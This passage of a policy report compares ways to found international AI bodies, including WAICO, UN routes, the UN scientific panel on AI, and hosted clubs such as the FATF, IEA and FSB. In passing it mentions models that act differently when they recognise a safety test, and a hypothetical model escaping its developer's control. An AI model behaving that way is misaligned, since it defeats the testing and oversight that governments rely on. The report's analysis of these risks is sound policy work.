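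Abstentions also explain the disagreement over the smallest possible Council. The Agreement can enter into force with three members, in which case two make a quorum. Magliveras says that one vote in favor could then carry a decision. This is true only if the other member present abstains. If both vote, one vote is only half, so both have to agree.

Magliveras is still right to worry that so small a Council could turn WAICO into a bilateral arrangement. Two of three members could adopt the rules of procedure, the financial regulations and the scale of contributions before most signatories had ratified. If China were one of the three, the other two could form a quorum and decide without it, and nothing in Article 7 gives China a veto. They would be unlikely to try, since the organization has its seat in China and will probably rely on Chinese support.

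A larger membership creates a different risk, that too few members will attend to make decisions. With 29 members, ten absences are enough to block every decision, because the remaining 19 are too few. Many of the signatories are small or poor countries that may struggle to send delegates to another AI meeting. If WAICO keeps growing but its members lose interest, the Council could be unable to approve a budget.

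### Who would pay

Members will pay annual contributions on a scale that the Council sets. Article 9 bases the scale on each state's contribution class in the Universal Postal Union (UPU), the UN agency that coordinates the world's postal services. The UPU has ten classes and another for the least developed countries. States in higher classes pay more. The Council may also consider a member's level of development and capacity to pay.

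Magliveras finds it unclear why the drafters chose the postal scale. One advantage is that it already exists, so members do not have to negotiate a new one. Its highest class also caps the richest members' contributions. That would limit China's share of the assessed contributions, but it could also leave a budget too small for what members expect.

WAICO may also accept contributions from governments, international organizations, companies, individuals and other entities. It may earn revenue from cooperative projects, which Magliveras takes to mean that it could sell services. The Council must approve outside contributions, and they must not restrict, distort or otherwise alter the organization's purposes or functions.

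Suppose a Chinese AI developer offers to pay for a training program built around its own models. The program would bring the developer customers, but it would also serve WAICO's aim of spreading access to AI, so the second condition might not stop it. The Council would have to decide whether the gift distorted the organization's work, and the members that wanted the training would have a vote.

### Supporters and critics

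Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Chinese President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South, or the world's developing countries. It also reports that Guterres said a handful of countries or companies cannot govern AI and that every nation needs a seat at the table. WAICO has a real claim to offer broad representation. SESEC cites an estimate by a Chinese government-linked center that WAICO's first 37 signatories cover nearly half of the world's land and population.

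Developing countries also have practical reasons to join. At the launch, Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years, cooperation centers with regional groups such as the African Union, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries, according to Caixin Global, a Chinese business news outlet. Cambodia's prime minister asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power. The promises are China's, and the Agreement does not oblige WAICO to fulfill them, so China could withdraw them without breaking the treaty. It also could have kept them without founding an organization.

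Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), makes a similar point in the institute's collection of expert views, *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026). On present evidence, she regards WAICO mostly as a container for work that China already does with individual countries. She expects it to spread Chinese norms more through the infrastructure and models that members adopt than through official documents. WAICO's function of matching supply with demand fits her account, since China is likely to be the main supplier.

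Michael Caster, of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, is more critical. He sees WAICO as one of several parallel institutions through which China promotes state control of information over human rights. He argues that WAICO can have this effect without replacing older bodies, because it can train officials, convene governments and help set technical standards, and members can then promote the results in more influential forums. His argument is plausible given WAICO's functions, but it is a prediction about an organization that had no track record when he wrote. He also calls China's bid for leadership more aspirational than impactful so far.

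Membership is also weak evidence that a government has taken China's side. Kazakhstan offered to host a regional WAICO office, but it has also joined Pax Silica, a US-led technology initiative. It wants technology from both powers and a say in the rules, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*. Other members may have the same aims.

The stronger concern is dependence on the host state. China proposed WAICO, provides its seat, ratified first and has promised most of the benefits that members can expect. Equal votes offer limited protection, because a member that hopes for training and computing power may hesitate to vote against the country that provides them. A Secretariat in Shanghai may also find it hard to publish unwelcome findings about Chinese models. The choice of the Secretariat's first head and China's share of the actual budget will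 be better evidence of WAICO's independence than the wording of the Agreement.

The United States and nearly all Western countries, including every EU member, are missing from SESEC's list of 37 signatories. Distrust of a Chinese-led organization probably explains this better than Magliveras's suggestion that some states will never join because they already have binding AI rules, as the EU does. China has AI rules too, and nothing in WAICO's functions requires a member to give up domestic law.

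How much their absence matters depends on what WAICO tries to do. It can train officials in Zambia or share open models with Laos without American help. Blablová thinks WAICO could also improve safety with its current members, by encouraging more rigorous testing of Chinese models as their use spreads. Studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to manipulate into unsafe behavior than comparable Western ones. WAICO would have much more difficulty setting worldwide limits on the most capable systems, because many of the developers are American and the United States has no seat on the Council.

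## Joining the United Nations system

WAICO's founders are setting it up outside the UN, although one of its functions is to promote convergence with the UN's work. Founders of a new body who want closer ties to the UN have three options: a subsidiary organ, a specialized agency or a related organization.

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) is setting up a center to help poorer countries in disputes with foreign investors. To work out where the center could fit, UNCITRAL's secretariat surveyed 74 entities for *Establishment of the Advisory Centre within the United Nations System*. Six were outside the UN system, and 28 got at least part of their money from the UN's regular budget, which member states fund through assessed contributions. The other 40, including UNICEF, the World Health Organization and the IAEA, were within the system but got their money from other sources.

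The UN calls this other money "extrabudgetary". The term is broader than "voluntary", because it covers not only gifts but also fees and the compulsory contributions that an organization collects from its own members. An AI agency could therefore require its members to pay without drawing on the UN's regular budget.

| | Subsidiary organ | Specialized agency | Related organization |
|---|---|---|---|
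| Who decides | The General Assembly | The founding states, then the UN's Economic and Social Council and the Assembly | The founding states, then the organization's governing body and the Assembly |
| Must states ratify? | No | Yes, the founding treaty | Yes, the founding treaty |
| UN staff and financial rules | Apply | Apply only if the agency adopts them | Apply only if the organization accepts them |
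| How far the UN can direct it | The Assembly can change its mandate or close it | The UN can make recommendations and ask for reports | Only as far as the relationship agreement provides |

### A body created by resolution

Article 22 of the UN Charter lets the General Assembly create subsidiary organs without ratification by national parliaments. A group of states drafts a resolution and usually attaches the new body's charter or terms of reference. The UN Secretariat estimates the cost, and the Assembly's 193 members then vote, with one vote each and no vetoes. Most resolutions need a simple majority of the members voting, while budget questions need two thirds.

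The Technology Bank, which helps the least developed countries with science and technology, shows how little joining the UN system can involve. The General Assembly created the bank, adopted its charter and extended the UN's 1946 immunities convention to it in a single resolution on 23 December 2016. The bank was operating by 2018. It relies on voluntary contributions, above all from Türkiye, which also provides its premises in Gebze.

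A subsidiary organ can use the UN's existing rules for hiring, purchasing, accounting and audit. This saves work at the start, and UNCITRAL's secretariat thought it might also save money. But the rules also set pay, which makes them less helpful to a body that needs to hire machine learning engineers quickly.

The Assembly keeps control of the bodies it creates. In July 2026 it reviewed the status of the Human Rights Council, founded in 2006, and decided to keep it as a subsidiary body. The next review will come between the Assembly's 90th and 95th sessions, roughly 2035 to 2041, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly decides to maintain Human Rights Council as subsidiary body* (2026). Two months later the Assembly backed a new UN learning institute. The UN's training institute and its staff college will operate as they are only until the transition ends, expected by the end of 2026,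 according to Global Issues' *General Assembly backs creation of new UN learning institute under UN80 reforms* (2026). A majority of governments could reorganize an AI testing body in the same way, without amending a treaty or asking the states that pay for it.

A research institute within the UN has somewhat more freedom. Five of the 40 entities in the survey are research and training institutes, such as the United Nations University in Tokyo. A board, typically of experts or officials from UN agencies, sets each institute's policies, approves its budget and reports to the Assembly or the Economic and Social Council. The institutes are funded by endowments, research grants and their host countries. This model would suit a center that studied AI's effects on employment. A center that needed the weights of unreleased models would have to persuade developers to trust an institution that answers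 to 193 governments.

### An organization linked to the UN by agreement

Once its founding treaty is in force, an organization that wants to become a specialized agency must meet the requirement in Article 57 of the UN Charter that it have "wide international responsibilities" in economic, social, cultural, educational, health or related fields. The Economic and Social Council, a UN organ of 54 elected states, negotiates a relationship agreement with it under Article 63, which the General Assembly must approve. A body that helped countries use AI in schools and hospitals would probably qualify, but an inspectorate concerned mainly with military dangers might not.

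The UN has little power over an agency that has joined its system. The Economic and Social Council can consult the agency, make recommendations to it and arrange for regular reports. Each side can send representatives to the other's meetings, where they may speak but not vote. The agency keeps its own members, budget and governing body.

A specialized agency can set its own pay if it stays outside the UN common system, which aligns salaries and benefits so that UN organizations don't compete with one another for staff. Most specialized agencies belong to the system, but the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund do not, because they need financial specialists and have to offer terms closer to those of other financial institutions. An AI agency would have an even stronger reason to stay out, since it would be competing with the leading AI developers for staff.

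Specialized agencies can also give companies a role. Private-sector members take part in governing the World Tourism Organization, the only UN agency where UNCITRAL's secretariat found this. That partly answers Chesterman's objection that organizations like the UN are ill-suited to direct participation by companies, although one case among fifteen agencies suggests that such participation is unusual.

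A related organization makes its agreement with the UN outside those articles, so it does not have to work in an economic or social field or get the consent of the Economic and Social Council. The IAEA, the International Criminal Court and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons all have this status.

The UN Secretary-General and the head of the organization typically sign the relationship agreement. The General Assembly and the organization's own governing body then approve it. Approval can take a long time, but the two sides can apply the agreement provisionally from the day they sign. Most agreements cover attendance at meetings, exchange of documents and paid use of UN interpreters and translators. Some also let staff carry UN travel documents or take employment disputes to a UN tribunal.

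The most valuable clause for an AI inspectorate would be one letting it report to the Security Council, as the IAEA can. In 2006 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Council, which later imposed sanctions that the agency could not have imposed itself. But the United States and China can each veto the Council's decisions, so the threat of sanctions would apply mainly to other countries.

### How the Advisory Centre chose

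UNCITRAL made this comparison for its planned Advisory Centre on International Investment Dispute Resolution. Many investment treaties allow a foreign company to take a government to arbitration. Over 130 economies have faced such claims, including about 80 developing countries, many of which can't afford good lawyers, according to UNCITRAL's *Statute of the Advisory Centre on International Investment Dispute Resolution (finalization)* (2026). The center would train officials and help governments with their cases.

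In July 2024, UNCITRAL approved in principle a draft founding treaty for the center, called the Statute. Delegates widely wanted the center to be part of the UN system at no cost to the regular budget. All three routes could meet that condition. Even a subsidiary organ can run entirely on outside money, as the Technology Bank does.

To make the center a subsidiary organ, drafters would have had to rewrite some of the draft's articles, because the draft gave the center full legal personality of its own and a subsidiary organ is legally part of the UN. To become a specialized agency, the center would have needed to show that help with investment disputes amounted to "wide international responsibilities". The secretariat suggested arguing that the center would contribute to economic development by letting poorer countries take part in the investment system on fairer terms, but the Economic and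 Social Council would still have had to agree.

Related status avoided both difficulties. UNCITRAL's *Summary of the third meeting on the operationalization of the Advisory Centre* (2026) records that delegates who met in Paris in December 2025 were already working on the understanding that the center should seek this status. Members would contribute under a formula based on the UN's own scale, and the center would also receive fees and gifts.

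Because the center would be independent, it also needed its own legal arrangements. Delegates in Paris discussed whether it should seek the immunities in the UN's 1946 convention, but some had doubts because the convention is very broad and was written for the UN's own activities. The meeting recommended that an interim secretariat draft separate rules and negotiate the relationship agreement.

UNCITRAL finalized the draft Statute at its session from 29 June to 10 July 2026 and decided to send it to the General Assembly, according to the UN Information Service's *UNCITRAL advances dispute settlement and digital trade work at its 59th session*. UNCITRAL did not manage to choose a seat. Eight governments had offered to host the headquarters or a regional office, and Thailand and Morocco were still competing for the headquarters. *Notes from UNCITRAL* (2026), by observers from the Russian legal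 research center ICLRC, reports that UNCITRAL left the location out of the text so that the dispute would not delay the treaty, and that it plans to recommend a location to the Assembly in 2027.

Under the secretariat's timetable, the Assembly would adopt the Statute between October and December 2026 and states would sign it from 2027. The United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)* page lists UNCITRAL's report on the agenda for the Assembly's legal committee's session of 5 October to 20 November.

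The Assembly's adoption of the Statute would fix its wording but not create the center. UNCITRAL's *Issues relating to the operationalization of the Advisory Centre* (2026), which contains the draft decision, recommends that the Assembly also call on states to become parties. The Paris meeting had recommended that the Statute enter into force only after 20 ratifications, including five from least developed countries, and once the members' expected contributions could cover the whole budget. Until the Statute enters into force, the center's governing committee can't meet to approve the agreement that would make the center a related organization.

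So the Assembly would act twice, first on the treaty and years later on the relationship agreement, with national ratifications in between, whereas the Technology Bank needed only one resolution. The Advisory Centre has an expected budget of only about $4.5 million and no power over anyone, yet at least two and a half years will have passed between approval in principle and the first signature. Founders of an AI agency who want related status will probably wait longer, unless the leading powers are unusually keen.

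### How two organizations created the climate panel

Existing organizations can also create a new body together, without a treaty or a direct role for the General Assembly. The World Meteorological Organization, a specialized agency, and the UN Environment Programme, a subsidiary organ, set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) this way in 1988. Both organizations' governing bodies approved the plan, and the panel first met in Geneva that November. The General Assembly endorsed the panel a month later.

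The IPCC has no legal personality of its own. Its secretariat is in the headquarters of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), and voluntary contributions to a trust fund pay for much of its work. All members of the UN or the WMO can take part. The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, less than two years after its first meeting, in time for the negotiations that produced the UN climate convention of 1992.

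A group of scientists had already been advising the UN on greenhouse gases. The United States wanted a process in which governments had more say, and the IPCC's procedures give governments a lot of control. Scientists write the chapters of each report, and governments accept these as a whole. But all participating governments must approve every line of the summary for policymakers, the part that most officials read, by consensus. The scientists attend the approval sessions and can object to wording that contradicts their chapters.

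This procedure gave governments a text they could rely on in negotiations. A delegation that has approved a sentence about warming can't easily dismiss it a year later as the opinion of foreign academics. In 1995 delegates argued at length over how to describe humanity's effect on the climate and settled on a cautious phrase, "discernible human influence", that even oil exporters accepted.

However, government approval sometimes left summaries with less information. In one 2014 summary, governments removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, because some feared how others would use the groupings in climate talks. The analysis stayed in the full report, which far fewer officials read. Approval also adds days of negotiation to years of drafting. This delay is less of a problem for climate science than for AI, where a summary may describe models that developers have already replaced.

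A founder could copy the method used to create the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988 by asking two UN agencies, such as the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, to create an AI panel jointly. This would be faster than negotiating a treaty, but the panel would have to satisfy both agencies and would depend on them for staff.

### The UN's own AI bodies

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both deal only with non-military AI.

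The panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes a list after an open call for candidates, and the Assembly appoints the members. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees can't serve. The first members come from all five of the UN's regional groups, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026).

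The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. A treaty that required American ratification would have let the United States stop the panel, but in the Assembly it had only one vote.

The panel has no staff or budget of its own comparable to a treaty organization's. The UN Secretariat's technology office supports it with help from other parts of the UN. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to provide this support within existing resources, so members avoided a new bill. However, the panel has to compete for staff time while the UN is cutting costs, and it would need voluntary contributions or another Assembly decision to fund much research.

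The UN's scientific panel on AI was set up to assess what existing studies show about AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, without prescribing policy or doing much original research. The UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* describes the panel's mandate as "strictly scientific, non-political". The panel can't test a model or require a company to answer a question. Unlike the IPCC, it doesn't need governments to approve its summary line by line, so it can publish faster and more bluntly. The drawback is that no government has to endorse what it publishes.

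The panel released its Preliminary Report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the appointments. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. At the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), Secretary-General Guterres called the panel the first global and fully independent scientific body of its kind. The report covers seven domains, according to UN News' *‘The science is here’* (2026). It warns that current safeguards can't keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities, according to a United Nations (2026) press release. A first comprehensive report will follow in 2027.

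The Global Dialogue is a meeting, not an organization. It was first held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside an existing UN summit on AI, and was co-chaired by the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Participants discussed topics including AI's social and economic effects and the gap in access between countries, and the panel presented its findings.

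The Dialogue's main product was a non-binding summary by the co-chairs. It records common ground on closing the gap in access, protecting human rights and children, and cooperating across borders. Few governments would oppose these aims, so their agreement is little evidence of whether they would accept limits on their own developers. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, still saw the meeting as a rare opportunity because other channels for cooperation between governments and outside groups are shrinking fast.

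A smaller group made more specific promises that summer. In talks led by France, advanced economies committed to building safety into AI systems, adapting chatbots to users' ages and acting together against AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. These subjects are also easier than the control of advanced models, but 163 delegations would have struggled to agree on such detail in two days.

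### A UN home or a separate scientific process

The UN's scientific panel has a partial rival in the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the AI summit that Britain held in November 2023. Bengio chairs both. The report's secretariat is at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). A founder planning another scientific body can compare the two.

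Legitimacy is the best argument for the UN. Nearly every government had a vote on the panel's members, and every government can use its findings without appearing to defer to Britain or the United States. According to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, the co-chairs described their report as a common baseline for governments everywhere, including those whose countries do not develop AI. A health ministry in a country without its own AI institute has few other sources of advice that no developer or major power controls.

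Universal membership does not ensure that every country will cooperate. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members, and American companies hold much of the unpublished evidence about the most capable models. The panel can invite those companies to share it, but a UN resolution gives them no particular reason to accept.

The first argument for a separate process is speed. The Safety Report's interim version came out in May 2024, a little over six months after governments commissioned it. UN members promised a scientific panel in September 2024 and got its preliminary report 21 months later. But negotiating the resolution and choosing the members took about 17 of those months, and the panel then wrote its report about as quickly as the Safety Report's interim version was written. Much of the delay therefore came from setting up the panel and need not recur every year, although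 the Assembly will have to appoint members again when their terms end.

The Safety Report's technical depth is harder for the UN to match. The report concentrates on general-purpose AI and its risks, while the panel's 40 members, who come from many disciplines, have to cover economies and societies as a whole. That breadth is useful to a government that worries more about jobs or schools than about loss of control over advanced models, but it leaves less room for questions such as whether a safety test can detect a model that behaves differently when it recognizes the test. The Safety Report's secretariat also works alongside professional model testers, but a report produced within one government's institute is easier for other governments to distrust.

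The UN is the better host for broad assessment, and the panel already does that work there. A founder who wants to study dangerous capabilities in unreleased models would do better with a smaller process outside the UN. The panel could then bring that process's published findings to all 193 governments. The two would have to avoid overworking the experts they share, such as Bengio, who already has a leading role in both.

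## Clubs of states and bodies hosted by an existing organization

A small scientific or testing process outside the UN doesn't need a founding treaty. Governments can set it up as a club, whose members choose whom to admit, and ask an existing organization to house it. They can do this in three main ways. Leaders can announce the club in a communiqué, the statement they issue after a summit. The council of an existing organization can create it by decision. Or the members can form an association or foundation under one country's private law, as the founders of several global health funds did.

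A body that exists only in a communiqué has no legal personality, so it can't employ anyone. If such a club wants to hire an engineer to run model tests, the host signs her contract, puts her on its payroll and gives her an office. The host is her legal employer, though she may take her instructions from the club. If the host is an international organization, its agreement with the host state will usually exempt her salary from income tax and protect her from lawsuits over her official work. The host's immunities can also protect the club's files from searches.

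### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, began as one item in the G7's 56-paragraph declaration, *Paris Economic Summit* (1989). In a list of measures against drugs, the leaders agreed to convene a task force of summit participants and "other countries interested in these problems" to review existing efforts against money laundering and consider new ones. France would call the first meeting, and a report was due by April 1990. The leaders did not mention staff, a budget or voting rules.

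*G-7 Financial Action Task Force Prepares for Recommendations* (Zagaris, 1989) reports that the group first met on 18 September 1989, nine weeks after the summit. Eight wealthy countries outside the G7 also took part by invitation: Australia, Austria, Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. The FATF (1990) explained that they were invited to add expertise and other points of view. The group's report contained forty recommendations. The British government published it on 19 April 1990, nine months after the summit (Hansard, 1990).

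For the first two years of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), France held the presidency and government experts did the work. The OECD set up a small secretariat for the group only in September 1991, according to the FATF's *Annual Report 1991-1992* (1992). By then ministers had agreed that the group would continue for at least three more years. It worked under temporary mandates until 2019, when ministers decided to make its mandate open-ended.

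The *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019) gives the FATF's host, the OECD, little control. The OECD provides the secretariat at its Paris headquarters, but the staff take their instructions from the FATF's president. The plenary of all members appoints the executive secretary, approves the budget and admits new members, all by consensus. Each member pays, through the OECD, the same base fee plus an amount based on the OECD's scale. The OECD itself is only an observer at the FATF, and China, India and Brazil are FATF members although they are not in the OECD.

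To join the task force in 2011, a country had to be "strategically important", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Financial Action Task Force* (2011). It also had to make money laundering a crime, require banks to identify customers and report suspicious transactions, take an active part in its regional body, and commit to carrying out the task force's recommendations within about three years. Founders of an AI club could similarly ask an applicant to have a working testing institute before it joins.

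The FATF's mandate states that it is not intended to create legal rights or obligations, which makes the FATF flexible. It suspended Russia's membership on 24 February 2023, although the mandate contains no procedure for suspension. A treaty organization would have had to find the power to do this in its treaty.

Because its members have no legal duties, the FATF has relied on them to examine one another. At first each government answered yes or no to whether it had carried out each recommendation, but the answers were neither informative nor objective. In 1991 the members therefore agreed on a stricter method. At least three examiners, from at least two countries, study a detailed questionnaire, visit the country under review and interview officials. Other members then debate the draft report. France, Sweden, Britain and Australia volunteered to be examined first. A club of governments that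 test AI models could examine each member's testing in the same way, without a treaty and without seeing any developer's weights.

### The International Energy Agency

The International Energy Agency (IEA) needed more legal force than the FATF. After the 1973 oil embargo, a group of importing countries wanted to hold emergency stocks and share oil in a crisis. A government that gives up oil during a shortage wants to know that the others are bound to do the same, so the founders combined a decision by the OECD's Council with a separate treaty.

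The OECD's *Decision of the Council Establishing an International Energy Agency of the Organisation* created the agency as an "autonomous body" within the OECD and listed sixteen participating countries. The Council adopted the decision on 15 November 1974, and it took effect that day. Finland, France and Greece abstained. Under the OECD's rules, an abstention does not stop the other members from going ahead, but a single vote against blocks a decision. Founders who use this route need every member of the host organization to vote in favor or abstain.

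Three days later the participating governments signed the treaty, the Agreement on an International Energy Program. They applied it provisionally, carrying it out as far as their own laws allowed before ratifying it. This let the agency's Governing Board meet the same month, about fourteen months before the treaty fully entered into force in January 1976. Provisional application worked partly because the OECD could supply offices and staff immediately.

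The OECD has more influence over the agency than over the FATF. The agency's staff belong to the OECD Secretariat, though they report to the agency on its work. The Governing Board appoints the executive director, but the 1974 decision requires the OECD's Secretary-General to propose or agree to the choice. The agency's budget is part of the OECD's. Only countries that take part in the agency and voted for the budget in the Governing Board can adopt it in the OECD Council, so that outsiders cannot block it. An AI body inside a larger organization would need a similar clause to prevent members of the host organization with no interest in its work from holding up its money.

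The host also restricts who can join. A candidate for IEA membership must belong to the OECD and hold oil reserves equal to 90 days of net imports, according to the IEA's *Membership*. India, one of the world's largest energy users, is not an OECD member. It applied for full IEA membership in October 2023, as Energy Monitor reported, and was still in discussions when ministers met in February 2026. The ministers invited Colombia, which had joined the OECD in 2020, to become the 33rd member, but invited Brazil only to begin the process of joining, according to the IEA. The agency has partly solved the problem with a looser "association" status. Its members and partners now account for more than 80 percent of global energy use, up from less than 40 percent ten years earlier.

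Being part of the OECD does not protect the International Energy Agency from pressure from its largest contributor, the United States, which provides about a quarter of its funding. Offshore Engineer's *US Threatens to Leave IEA Unless Agency Reforms on Climate Issues* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the United States would either reform the agency or leave it because he objected to its work on climate change.

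### The Financial Stability Board

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial regulators. It began as a forum that G7 finance ministers and central bank governors founded in 1999. In April 2009, during the financial crisis, G20 leaders turned the forum into the FSB and widened its membership. The new board first met that June, and its members adopted a charter in September, but the FSB still had no legal personality.

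In June 2012 the G20 leaders endorsed a revised charter for the Financial Stability Board (FSB) and chose what the FSB (2020) calls a gradual approach to making it an institution. On 28 January 2013 the members established the FSB as a non-profit association under Swiss law, with its seat in Basel. The FSB (2013) announced that day that the aim was to give it an enduring basis, legal personality, stronger governance and more financial autonomy. Under Article 60 of the Swiss Civil Code, an association becomes a legal person once it has written articles showing that it intends to be one, so no parliament had to ratify the change.

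The members of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) are institutions rather than states. Its articles of association allow finance ministries, central banks, supervisors, international financial institutions and standard-setting bodies to join, and its plenary decides which to admit. By a recent count in one of its financial reports, the FSB had 70 member institutions from 25 jurisdictions and international bodies, and up to 40 staff. This model would suit an AI body whose natural members are testing institutes or regulators, since each could join in its own name.

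The host is the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks and is also in Basel. It houses the FSB under a renewable five-year service agreement, according to the FSB's *Organisational Structure and Governance*. The two signed the first agreement on the day the association was founded, and under it the bank has supplied the vast majority of the FSB's funding and services. The FSB can sign contracts in its own name, but it would struggle to operate if the bank declined to renew. That risk is probably small, because many of the central banks that own the host also sit in the FSB. An AI body would rarely have a host whose owners overlapped so much with its own members.

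| Body | How governments founded it | Time to first meeting | Who can join | Host's influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FATF | G7 communiqué, July 1989 | 9 weeks | Countries and organizations that all members accept | Low: the OECD supplies the staff, but they answer to the FATF's president |
| IEA | OECD Council decision and a separate treaty, November 1974 | Days | OECD members with enough oil reserves | Considerable: a say over the director, a shared budget and a limit on membership |
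| FSB | G20 communiqué, April 2009; Swiss association since 2013 | 12 weeks | Financial authorities and international bodies that the plenary admits | Low over its decisions, but the bank provides most of its money |

The statutes of the IAEA and IRENA both took much longer to enter into force after signature. But the times in the table leave out earlier diplomacy, and the FSB built on a ten-year-old forum.

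### The Global Partnership on AI

The Global Partnership on AI is a hosted club that moved closer to its host, the OECD, over time. Fourteen countries and the European Union launched it in June 2020, and the OECD provided the secretariat. Two centers of expertise, in Montreal and Paris, supported working groups of outside experts on subjects such as responsible AI and the future of work.

Under this arrangement, experts chose and ran projects with support from centers that Canada and France largely funded, while governments met in a separate council. Meanwhile, the OECD had its own AI principles, experts and AI Policy Observatory, and most of the partnership's members also belonged to the OECD.

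In July 2024, in New Delhi, the members of the Global Partnership on AI agreed to merge it with the OECD's AI work under the partnership's name. Governments presented the merger as a way to combine expertise and let all members take part on an equal footing. The merged body had 44 member countries, including non-OECD countries such as India, Brazil, Serbia and Singapore. The merger also reduced duplication, since the same officials no longer had to follow two programs run from the same building.

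The merger only partly resolves one objection that Erdélyi and Goldsmith raised to an OECD home for AI, that it leaves out most of the world. Six additional countries got a place in the AI work without joining the OECD, but about 150 UN members still had none. The partnership also lost some independence, since it now depends on the OECD for its program as well as its secretariat. That loss is probably acceptable for a body that compares national policies and publishes advice.

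### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's AI convention, like the Biological Weapons Convention, is a treaty run from within an existing organization, in this case a human rights organization separate from the European Union. Parties must ensure that AI activities respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must report on what they have done within two years of joining. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) contains the treaty's full text.

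Under Article 23, the parties meet in a conference, and the Council of Europe's existing secretariat assists them. They need no new headquarters or immunities. Parties outside the Council of Europe help pay for the conference, and each negotiates its contribution with the organization's Committee of Ministers.

The committee must also approve any amendment to the convention before the parties can accept it. It decides whether to invite countries that did not help to draft the convention, although every existing party must agree first. The United States, Canada and Japan helped to draft it and can join, but they have no vote on the committee. A government that plans to give sensitive work to a host organization's secretariat should therefore check who controls that organization, as well as who sits in the new conference.

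Using an existing secretariat does not make ratification faster. Nine months after the convention opened for signature, the European Commission was still proposing that the EU conclude it. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, so the EU would count toward the five but not the three. If both conditions were met on 15 December 2026, a three-month waiting period would end on 15 March, and the convention would enter into force on the first day of the next month, 1 April 2027.

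The convention would be of limited use for controlling the most advanced models. It excludes national defense and mostly excludes research on systems not yet made available. Parties also don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

The least formal option is for governments to agree to talk. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The arrangement has no treaty or host organization, and officials on each side remain employees of their own governments.

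The two governments that matter most to advanced AI can start such a dialogue without asking anyone else, an advantage no treaty or UN body can offer them. The drawback is that when governments write little down, each can describe a different agreement, and later officials have nothing to hold the other side to. Accounts differed in this way two months later, when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said AI should stay under human control, according to Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed on a human role in all military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

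An incident channel is still worth having on these terms. If a model escaped its developer's control or an AI-run cyberattack looked like an act of war, officials would need to reach someone within hours. They could do this without a founding treaty, but they would need named contacts and a shared idea of what counts as an incident.

### Research on informal and hosted bodies

In *Organization without Delegation* (2013), the political scientists Felicity Vabulas and Duncan Snidal defined an informal intergovernmental organization as a group of states with an explicit shared purpose, identified members and regular meetings, but no binding treaty and no independent secretariat. Erdélyi and Goldsmith took the six trade-offs they applied to AI from the paper's explanation of why governments choose this form.

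In a later dataset, Vabulas and Snidal counted about 260 informal organizations and found that they had become much more common in recent decades, while growth in the number of formal ones had slowed. This shows that governments like informal bodies, but not that they achieve more, since a group that meets every year and changes nothing is still counted.

Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), which draws lessons for AI from bodies including the FATF and the FSB, similarly argues that treaty-based commitments had a better chance just after the Second World War than they do now, when formal and informal bodies share the work. Microsoft develops AI and may prefer rules without legal force, but the record of recent decades supports its description.

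Hosting can also affect how much control governments have over a new body, because staff of existing international organizations often help to design new ones. In *Organizational Progeny* (2014), Tana Johnson found that such staff had taken part in designing roughly two thirds of the organizations she examined. Governments had fewer means of control, such as vetoes and direct power over the budget, over those bodies than over bodies they designed alone. One explanation is that international staff know the subject, write the first drafts and prefer a body that a single government can't stop. Another is that governments leave design to the staff when they care less about the outcome, so the staff may not have caused the looser control.

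The OECD cases fit her argument loosely. The OECD's Secretary-General submitted a note on the energy program before the Council created the IEA, and the Council's decision gave him a say over its director. G7 leaders created the FATF without a host, and its members later kept the staff under the president's orders. But the IEA's governments kept firm control of its budget, so the involvement of a host's officials does not determine every provision.

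Weaker control by governments can be an advantage. A testing body must be able to report that a model from a powerful member's leading company is dangerous. If that member can dismiss the director or veto the report, few outsiders will trust the results. Founders who want independence have good reason to let an experienced secretariat help write the first draft, while those who want control should write it themselves.

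### Legitimacy and reach

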